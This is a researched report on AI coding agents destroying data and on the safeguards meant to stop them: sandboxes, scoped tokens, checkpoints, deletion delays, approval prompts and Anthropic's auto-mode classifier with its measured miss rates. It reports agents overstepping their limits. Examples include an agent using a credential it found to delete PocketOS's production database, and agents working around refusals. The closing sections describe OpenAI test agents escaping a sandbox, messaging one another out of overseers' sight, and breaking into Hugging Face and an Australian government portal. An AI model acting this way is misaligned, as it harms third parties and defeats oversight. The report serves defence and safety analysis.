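Publishing can also carry the agent's mistakes into the live database. In July 2025 Digital Watch reported that developers had to move changes into production by hand. Replit now applies structural changes from the development database to the live one when the user publishes, including deleted tables and columns. If the agent removes a column while tidying up, the live database can lose that column and everything in it. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of production, and waits for approval. Even a renamed column can lose its contents if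 the user doesn't confirm the rename when Replit asks. These checks help users who understand the warnings, but many vibe coders wouldn't.

The restriction also covers only databases that Replit manages. Replit advises users to check their app's stored secrets for a connection to another service, such as Supabase, because the app may be using that database instead. The agent's access to that database depends on the stored key.

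Some older apps shared a database with their copies for much longer, because a copied ("forked") app kept the original's database address. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

Replit has also delivered the planning-only mode that Masad promised. In Plan Mode, users can discuss and outline work without the agent changing any code, according to a Replit introduction quoted by PulseAugur, a site that collects AI announcements. HackerNoon reported in July 2025 that Claude Code and other tools were getting read-only modes too. Such a mode would have let Lemkin ask questions safely during his code freeze, but SaaStr considers the lack of an enforceable freeze a problem on every vibe coding platform.

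### Sandboxes

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files an agent's commands, and any programs they start, can change. It can also restrict network connections. The operating system checks each attempt to change a file as it happens, so the command's wording doesn't matter. That is why Leong's sandbox stopped even the attempts that went through symbolic links.

According to daily.dev's *Every dev should know about AI sandboxes*, Claude Code sandboxes its agent with Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. The hosting companies Vercel and E2B use small virtual machines, which give the agent a computer of its own. Replit planned a sandbox to stop its agent from accidentally erasing key files, according to a summary on Plushcap.

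A sandbox works best against commands that act on the wrong location. The command that wiped the Mac user's home folder would have deleted only three project folders if a sandbox had limited it to the project folder. A sandbox would probably also have saved the Google Antigravity user's D: drive. In the Windows junctions case, it would have helped only if the live files were outside the permitted area.

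Sandboxes protect much less against a bad choice inside the permitted area. In the test by Qu and colleagues, the agent deleted the only copy of some credentials from the folder it was supposed to tidy. A sandbox must let the agent change that folder, or the agent can't do the job.

Remote systems are harder to protect with a sandbox. A sandbox can block the network or allow only listed addresses, but an agent that works on a cloud service usually needs that service on the list. The request that deleted PocketOS's database went to the general address of Railway's API and identified the volume by an ID. A rule that let an agent reach Railway for staging would also have allowed this request.

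Users can also turn sandboxes off, as they had in the GPT-5.6 deletions that Vaughan collected.

### Keys with less access

An agent whose access token has a narrow scope can do less damage, even if it ignores every instruction. Abdelwahab writes that a token's scope should match the task. Railway's ordinary tokens can cover a whole account, a team's workspace, one project or one environment within a project.

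All of these limits restrict where a token works, but PocketOS also needed a limit on what its token could do. The company had created the token to manage web domains, presumably for the live service. A token restricted to the production environment would probably have been enough, but it might still have been able to delete the production volume. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the loss. Railway's closest equivalent is OAuth, a login method in which the user grants specific permissions, but Railway designed it for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

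Railway now encourages agents to connect through its server for MCP, a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. The agent then gets short-lived access to a fixed set of tools, and no key stays on the disk for another agent to find. Abdelwahab concludes that an agent can't "go rogue" this way, but that applies only to agents that use the server. An agent with a terminal can still send its own request with any key it finds, as Cursor's agent did.

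Railway also has a Guardrails feature that lets team administrators disable certain actions for ordinary members, but the two policies available when Abdelwahab wrote covered public web addresses and network connections, not deletion. Administrators can also restrict an environment so that other members can't see its settings, where companies often keep keys. An agent working for an ordinary member would be less likely to find a production key there, but this wouldn't help a founder whose agent runs with an administrator's login.

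After the Kiro outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. A second engineer might notice that a colleague has more permissions than the job needs before an agent can use them. But if the reviewer approves only the access, the agent's later commands may run without anyone checking them. Someone working alone, as Lemkin was, also has no peer to do the review.

### What checkpoints miss

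Many coding tools offer checkpoints to undo their agent's work. These reverse edits very well, but most don't cover deletions made through shell commands, which caused several of the worst losses.

| Tool | What a checkpoint covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files that Claude changes with its editing tools | Shell commands, most edits by subagents, linked files, most changes made outside the session |
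| Gemini CLI | The whole project folder, just before a file-editing tool runs | Anything outside the project, and everything if the user hasn't turned the feature on |
| Cursor | The agent's changes to the code | The user's own edits, and cloud sessions, which have no restore button |
| Kiro | Files that the agent changes with its built-in tools | Shell commands and tools connected through MCP |
| Agentforce | Project files after every tool use, including commands | Databases and cloud services |

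Claude Code makes a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt. It keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic warns that rewinding to a checkpoint usually doesn't undo edits made by a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job. Rewinding also skips symbolic links and hard links, and shows a warning with the number of files skipped.

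According to Google's documentation, Gemini CLI commits the complete state of the project to a hidden Git repository before the agent edits a file. If a shell command later deletes a file, an earlier snapshot may still contain it, even if the agent never edited that file. Claude Code's checkpoints can't restore a file that Claude hasn't edited.

But the feature is off by default, and it might not have helped Gupta even if he had turned it on. His agent worked through shell commands, so there may have been no edit to trigger a snapshot. The hidden repository is also in the user's home folder, so a command like the one that wiped the Mac would delete it.

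Tabnine's command-line agent has a similar design. It takes a snapshot when an edit is waiting for the user's approval, but not for shell commands or in the mode where the agent runs without asking, which is when an undo would be most useful.

Cursor stores its checkpoints on the user's computer. They track only the agent's changes, and Cursor tells users to rely on Git for permanent history. In the 2026 bug report *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a user found that restoring a checkpoint reversed only the main agent's edits. Cloud agents have no restore button, and according to a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, this is deliberate because the changes happen on a remote machine. The code editor's own file history isn't a reliable substitute, because some of the agent's edits bypass it, according to a reply in *Agent file edits do not create a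 Timeline/Local History entry*.

Restoring a checkpoint can also destroy data. In *Lost dozens of files*, a Cursor user says the agent moved the app's code with a command and broke the app. When the user restored an earlier checkpoint, Cursor removed the files from their new location without putting them back in the old one. This is one user's report, but the failure is plausible for a tool that doesn't track files moved by commands. AWS warns that reverting a file in Kiro also discards any changes the user made to it by hand after the checkpoint.

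Salesforce says its coding agent, Agentforce, makes a checkpoint after each tool use, including commands. If a command deletes a project file, the previous checkpoint should still have it. But the checkpoints are stored in a Git repository, so they don't protect databases or cloud services.

Replit's checkpoints can still include the database, but restoring it has become more complicated since Lemkin restored his. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback restores the database only if the user selects it, and then only the development copy. The production database needs a separate point-in-time restore, which returns it to its state at a chosen moment.

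Because the rollback leaves live data unchanged, a user can reverse a code change without overwriting recent orders. But someone who did what Lemkin did might press the rollback button, see that the live data was still missing and wrongly conclude that it was permanently lost.

Replit also lets users move forward again if they have rolled back too far, so a rollback is less likely to destroy later work. Once the user makes new changes, the later checkpoints become part of a separate branch of the history.

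### Railway's 48-hour delay

Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, hides or disconnects data and destroys it only after a waiting period. Before the PocketOS loss, Railway had this in its dashboard but not in the interface the agent used. In another post, on how the delay works, Abdelwahab describes code that deleted a volume immediately if the delay setting was off or details such as the user's identity were missing.

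Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway made its API wait 48 hours before deleting a volume, as its dashboard does. It now delays deleting the backups too. With these delays, the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April would have had two days to reverse the mistake.

The August 2026 forum thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted* shows the new rule working. The customer meirelon deleted a volume and received a success message, but the volume still appeared in the list. The customer assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it, but Railway had scheduled the deletion and emailed a link for cancelling it. An agent could easily make the same mistake and look for another way to delete the volume, so the delay has to apply to every method of deletion.

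A 48-hour recovery window can also close over a weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at five on Friday afternoon, a team that doesn't check its email until Monday will miss the window. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, but the owner has to ask support to restore it.

The larger gap is that the delay applies to storage volumes, while many destructive commands run inside the database. Some time after Railway's fix, a customer lost the tables of a live business database to `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, which deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer, docrocket-mad, cited Abdelwahab's post about the disaster backups and asked Railway to check for one.

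According to the answer on the forum, this case was very different from PocketOS, where someone had deleted a volume. Here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command, which Railway could not reverse without backups that the customer had set up. It is unclear from the answer why Railway couldn't use an offsite copy from before the command, if it had one. The customer had saved the database's files and was trying to rebuild the tables from the write-ahead log, where Postgres records changes before applying them.

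No coding agent appears in the thread, but agents run this kind of command too. The same gap would have affected the agents that ran `DROP TABLE` on production in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*.

### Deletion protection and tested backups

Deletion protection makes a system refuse to delete something until someone turns the protection off. After losing the DataTalks.Club platform, Grigorev enabled this protection in both Terraform and AWS. Either one should have stopped `terraform destroy` before it deleted the database, giving him time to notice that Terraform had the wrong list.

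Grigorev points out that anyone who deliberately disables these protections from the command line can still delete the database. An agent with his credentials could do the same, and some agents try to get around a refusal so they can finish the task. The setting protects well against an action aimed at the wrong target, but less well against an agent that treats the deletion as necessary.

Grigorev also changed his backups. The old ones had disappeared with the database, so he added copies that Terraform doesn't manage, including some in S3, Amazon's file storage. S3 now keeps earlier versions of each file, so an ordinary deletion can be reversed. But if these copies are in the same AWS account, an agent with full access might still be able to remove them. He is considering separate accounts for development and production in his next project, which would help if the backups were also out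 of reach of the agent's key.

His most useful change may be the nightly restore test. AWS makes its usual backup at 2 a.m., and an hour later a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program counts the rows in one table to check that the database works, stops the database but keeps it so that he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous night's copy.

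This gives him a recent database that he can start quickly in an emergency. The check counts the rows in only one table, so it doesn't show that the other tables are complete. The nightly copy can also be almost a day out of date. The system deletes a database every night, so it needs permission to delete databases and must always pick the right one. Deletion protection on the live database makes that routine safer.

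Grigorev made two changes that address the cause more directly. He moved Terraform's state file to S3, so he can no longer leave it behind when he changes computers. For Terraform, agents now only write a plan, which he reads before running the commands himself. This second change would have prevented the loss if he had read the plan carefully, but it gives up much of the convenience of an agent.

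### What would have helped PocketOS?

At PocketOS, an agent working on staging used an account-wide token it had found to delete the volume that held the live database and its backups. The table covers each safeguard separately, as if everything else had happened the same way.

| Safeguard | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate staging and production environments | None | PocketOS already had both, and the token worked across them |
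| Planning-only mode | None | The user wanted the agent to make changes, so the mode would have been off |
| Sandbox limited to the project folder | Uncertain | It would have prevented the loss only if the token was outside the folder and the sandbox also blocked reading there |
| Sandbox with a list of permitted addresses | Uncertain | It would have prevented the loss unless the staging work needed Railway on the list |
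| Token limited to staging | Prevented | Railway should have refused a request to delete production storage |
| Token limited to production | Probably none | The token would still have covered the volume |
| Token limited to changing domains | Prevented | The token could not have deleted storage |
| Peer review of production access | Uncertain | A reviewer might have questioned the token, but nobody at PocketOS knew what it could do |
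| Cursor's checkpoints or Git | None | Both store code, and the data was at Railway |
| Deletion protection on the volume | Probably prevented | The first request would have failed, though the agent might have tried to turn the protection off |
| Railway's 48-hour delay | Shortened | Crane could have cancelled the deletion soon after he noticed it |
| Nightly backup outside Railway | Shortened | PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings, plus the time needed to restore them |

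A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, but PocketOS created the token for work on domains, and a staging token wouldn't have worked if those domains belonged to the live service. A token limited to domains would have been the best choice, but Railway's ordinary tokens didn't offer that limit. The staff also had no reason to look for a narrower token, because they didn't know theirs could delete storage.

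Railway's deletion delay would have helped even if PocketOS had known none of this. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so with the delay the outage might have lasted less than an hour instead of about two days. Restoring from a backup outside Railway would have been slower, but that backup would also have protected against a `DROP` command inside the database. A company that handles bookings for other businesses should have both.

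Cooper first replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had evals, or tests of AI behaviour, for this. Abdelwahab mentions such tests for the Railway Agent, the company's own assistant, which prepares destructive operations for the user to review. PocketOS was using another company's agent, which sent its request directly to Railway's interface. A provider can't rely on testing its own agent, since customers will also use other companies' agents.

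### Rewinding the whole environment

Patil and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people can often judge an agent's action more easily after seeing the result than before approving it. Judging afterward only works if the result can be reversed or the possible damage is small, so they proposed software that combines an undo with limits on the harm an action can do. Databases already offer a version of this. A program can group its changes into a transaction, check the result, and then commit the changes or cancel them all.

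Coding agents change more than databases, though. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, gives the example of an agent debugging a broken web application. After a few steps, its changes extend beyond the database tables into the rest of the computing environment. Undoing the database changes would leave the others in place.

DAPLab released two open-source systems in June 2026. StateFork gives agents a common way to copy and restore a computing environment, and Waypoint does the copying at the level of the operating system. An agent can copy its environment partway through a task, try a risky repair in one copy, and return to the earlier state if the repair fails. Copying has to be fast because an agent may need a copy before many of its steps.

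Companies sell similar products. *Fly's new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes* (Willison, 2026) describes one from the hosting company Fly.io, a sandbox that can save checkpoints of its whole state. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, was enthusiastic about it and disclosed that Fly sponsors some of his work.

These tools are most useful when the agent works alone in its copy because, as Waghmare and Sufi found, restoring a shared file can destroy someone else's later changes. But the agent's work eventually has to reach the real system, where a database change that looked fine in the copy can delete live data. The team therefore still needs a backup of the live system.

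### Payments, messages and disclosures

Restoring an environment doesn't reverse what has already happened outside it. It can also make things worse, because an agent that returns to an earlier point may repeat an action it already took. For example, if an agent charges a customer's card, fails to send the receipt, and then restarts from the state before the charge, it may charge the card twice.

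A program that restarts partway through a task can avoid repeating a completed step, such as a payment, if it saved a record of that step. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, points out that this fails if the payment goes through but the record is lost. The payment company also needs to recognise the repeated request, usually through an identifier sent with both attempts. This safeguard, called idempotency, prevents a second charge, but a mistaken first charge still needs a refund.

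A delay can protect messages just as Railway's delay protects volumes. If an email waits in a queue for ten minutes, the user can cancel it before it is sent. The delay is a drawback when the message is urgent, such as a warning about an outage.

Disclosures are harder still, because the owner's data may look normal afterwards. A nightly restore test would pass even if an agent had posted the customer list on a public page. The useful protections here limit access, for example by giving the agent made-up customer records or a key that can't read the real ones.

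## Does asking a person to approve each action help?

Many coding tools also ask the user for permission before the agent acts. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves or rejects each command or file change before the agent carries it out. A user who read every request carefully would have a fair chance of stopping a command like the one that deleted the Mac user's home folder.

People approve nearly every action. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which a second model decides whether to approve actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has since become the default on every plan.

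### Why people stop reading the prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Many of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that users do read plans.

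The usual explanation is approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many similar requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read carefully is probably lower. One interviewee said that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of using an agent.

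Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow anything run through Python or a similar language, which is almost the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user's habit of automatically approving actions contributed to the damage. Some of these users knowingly accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

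*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting helps only when the agent goes wrong slowly enough for the user to step in.

Asking a person for approval more often can make an agent less safe if the person's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, and recommends treating human attention as a limited budget. Whether the result holds in practice depends on how quickly real reviewers tire.

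### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what a command will do. In 31 of the 290 reports of file damage, the approval prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed the command but not how it would affect the files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

The Windows junctions case has the same problem. A prompt might have shown the developer a cleanup script for a test copy he wanted rebuilt, but he would have needed to know how Python treats junctions to see the danger. Grigorev saw the `terraform destroy` command before it ran, but a list of what it would delete, including the live database, would have been more useful to him.

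Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much better information helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
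|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, though it seems to have saved time. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they had only 12 decisions to make and no other work. Better prompts take about twice as long to answer, which would be hard to sustain over a hundred requests.

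### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment and knew that they were in a coding study and being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

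The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers rejected. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

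| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. Having a person click through prompts in addition to auto mode would therefore have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

The test probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no data to lose and someone paid to complete a session has a reason not to slow it down. Fatigue can't explain the whole result, since even the freshest testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where people only had to judge requests, those with the most basic prompt rejected 45% of the unsafe ones. The commands were different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that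 how well people catch unsafe commands depends heavily on the set-up.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who rejected everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, and Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment. The dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, so they may have been easier for the classifier to catch than those in real work.

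Yan (2026) got a result more favourable to human review in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules in advance.

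The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than human approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. So people who approved each action did about 6 points better than the automated reviewer, although a gap that small could be chance. The reviewer was not Anthropic's classifier, and the tasks were not programming. People may have done relatively well because 18 requests is probably too few to cause much fatigue.

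The rules failed mainly because participants put off deciding what to allow. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

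### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets some actions run without a check, including reading files and editing files inside the project folder. The second model, the classifier, checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside that folder.

The classifier uses the user's messages and the agent's commands to check each action against more than twenty rules, which cover risks such as irreversible deletion, weakened security, searching for credentials and changes to shared systems. It then judges whether the user authorised that particular action. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

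The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information more carefully. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, but the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Anthropic says auto mode caught the mismatch. A similar check might have flagged the agent at PocketOS when it searched for a key, since searching for credentials is on the list of actions to block.

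When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it tested the mode's classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped while working for Anthropic employees. The classifier let about nine of them (17%) through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The classifier's first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, so Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

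In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. In one, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including whether a project has uncommitted work before a command that could discard it, and whether code is about to go to a public or private destination. The classifier also has a category of actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, that it is never supposed to approve. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks before and after some of these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

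The published miss rates of 17%, 11% and 7% come from different tests, so they don't establish steady progress. The first is for real cases of overeager agents, the second for obviously dangerous commands shown to testers, and the third for deliberate attacks. The Apollo result is good evidence of improvement because it compares the same classifier before and after the changes. The August article gives no new miss rate for real overeager actions, which are the closest match to the losses described earlier.

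### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It reports that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. It counted an action as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

These are shares of only the sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review. The sessions come only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a model graded the harm. Nobody can turn these shares into accident rates without knowing how often the pipeline flags each kind of session.

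Suppose the pipeline flags 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Then about 6 of every 100,000 manual sessions would include serious harm, compared with about 7 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode's advantage would disappear, even though the percentages would be the same. If auto mode sessions are flagged less often than manual ones, its true advantage would be larger than it appears from Anthropic's figures.

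Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each command himself when he works on live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because the work is more dangerous, even if manual review is no worse than auto mode. In the tester experiment everyone had the same task, so it avoids this problem and is the stronger evidence for Anthropic's claim.

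### Why another test found that 81% got through

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode in April 2026. The researchers wrote 128 requests for four kinds of operations work and placed the things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it had to leave alone. A typical request was to cancel a stale job when several jobs had nearly the same name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests, and another Claude model judged whether each change stayed within what the user had authorised.

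| Task | Actions beyond the user's request | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 | 53% |
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 | 93% |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81% |

Part of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from including edits that auto mode doesn't check in the 81%. Of the 115 misses, 51 were such edits, made to files inside the project folder. The simulated systems kept their records in these files, so editing one could represent deleting something real. Many companies keep those records on a remote service, where the agent would normally have to run a command that the classifier does check. The miss rate was still 70% among the actions that the classifier judged.

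Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the stress test's harder cases. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had noticed afterwards, so mistakes subtle enough to escape notice would be missing. The stress test consists almost entirely of subtle mistakes. The classifier also doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands, so it often can't check whether a job belongs to the user. Anthropic accepts this limitation because an attacker could hide instructions in those results.

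The classifier also wrongly blocked more actions, stopping 20% of those that were within the request. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%. Ji and colleagues say their 81% rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. For everyday programming, 17% is probably the better guide, but the rate may be much closer to 81% for a request like "delete the old ones" in an account full of similar names.

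*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found a modest benefit in a later test of 682 programming tasks that each contained a hazard. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval system and 14.8% with auto mode. In a second set, where the harm came from a tool in the project that the user had asked the agent to run, auto mode reduced the rate from 71.6% to 62.7%. The agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models, so these results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product.

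Wu and colleagues had more success with their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the changes to a model that keeps or discards them. Harm fell to 6.7% on the first set and 7.8% on the second, and the system blocked only 1% of the harmless versions of the same commands. It works because the model judges a command by its effect rather than its wording. It wouldn't have helped much at PocketOS, because a trial run without a network connection would have shown that the command tried to contact Railway, but not what the request would delete there.

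### Which actions still need a person?

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves, although people in one test caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Those people were answering a stream of mostly harmless requests about a project that wasn't theirs, whereas someone who gets two requests a day, both about their own database, has more reason to read them. None of these experiments tests that situation directly, and the 17% catch rate early in a session suggests that fewer prompts may not be enough.

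Users seem to want fewer, better questions. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often an agent checks in, 11 preferred to hear from the agent at key milestones. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. The evidence supports keeping a human decision for a short list of actions:

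- Deleting or overwriting data that has no independent backup, including changes to the structure of a live database.
- Choosing between similar targets when the request doesn't say which one. The user usually knows the answer, and the classifier often can't find it out.
- Using a credential that the user didn't provide for the task, or giving the agent more access.
- Turning off a protection, such as deletion protection or backups.
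- Sending messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages.

For the most dangerous actions, it may be safer for the person to do the work than to approve it. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. Grigorev now does much the same with Terraform. Doing the work takes more steps than clicking "approve", which gives the person more chances to notice a mistake.

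The request should also state what the user could lose. At PocketOS, a useful one would have read, "This deletes the live database and its backups. Your newest other copy is three months old." Cursor could not have known all of that, but Railway knew what the volume held, so the cloud provider is often better placed to ask. It has to ask the person directly, for example by email, because an agent that holds the key could approve the request itself.

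Some users, such as engineers at Nuro, leave agents running overnight, so there may be nobody to answer an approval request. In most cases the agent can finish the rest of the job and leave the deletion until morning, which uses a little extra disk space.

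## What happens when an agent's action reaches outsiders?

The safeguards described so far protect the person who runs the agent. That person can limit its access, read its requests and keep a backup. PocketOS's customers lost bookings because a supplier used a coding agent, and they could take none of these precautions. In 2026 agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also got into the systems of organisations that had never agreed to deal with them.

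Most of these agents were taking tests rather than helping a programmer, but many behaved like the agent at PocketOS. When they hit an obstacle, they looked for a way round it, often using credentials that somebody had left where they could find them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could really do, and it relied on a sandbox to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped the sandbox on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems to find material that would help them with the test. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for companies and researchers.

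They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's dataset servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read production credentials and some private data. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's postmortem, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That helps explain the agent's behavior, but the company still lost control of its private code.

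Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was affected. An alert went off inside OpenAI's network on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the breach it had announced. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail because it is how OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

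Hugging Face was dealing with the breach before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. A smaller organisation with nobody watching its systems would have depended on OpenAI's alert.

The agents also used other people's accounts. One belonged to a user of a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and the agents kept files there for several days. They took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. OpenAI found no evidence of damage to Organization 1's systems, and Modal says its platform was not compromised.

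### The warnings before July

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to get around a block on internet access because it needed online files to complete a spreadsheet task. Within days, agents in separate sandboxes were leaving one another messages on an internal server. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around then an internal team saw the messages and the forbidden access.

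A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the internal server offline. OpenAI then found that the agents had taken administrator control of the server. It removed the compromised system and closed the route they had used. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the next day the agents got back onto the internet by another route.

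OpenAI admits that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, and says the people in charge of incident response didn't know at the time how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt writes that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had set for the investigation. The account of May and June therefore rests mainly on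 OpenAI's own report.

### Fourteen weeks in Australia

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a public-facing portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this on 24 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese said the company had taken too long to reveal it.

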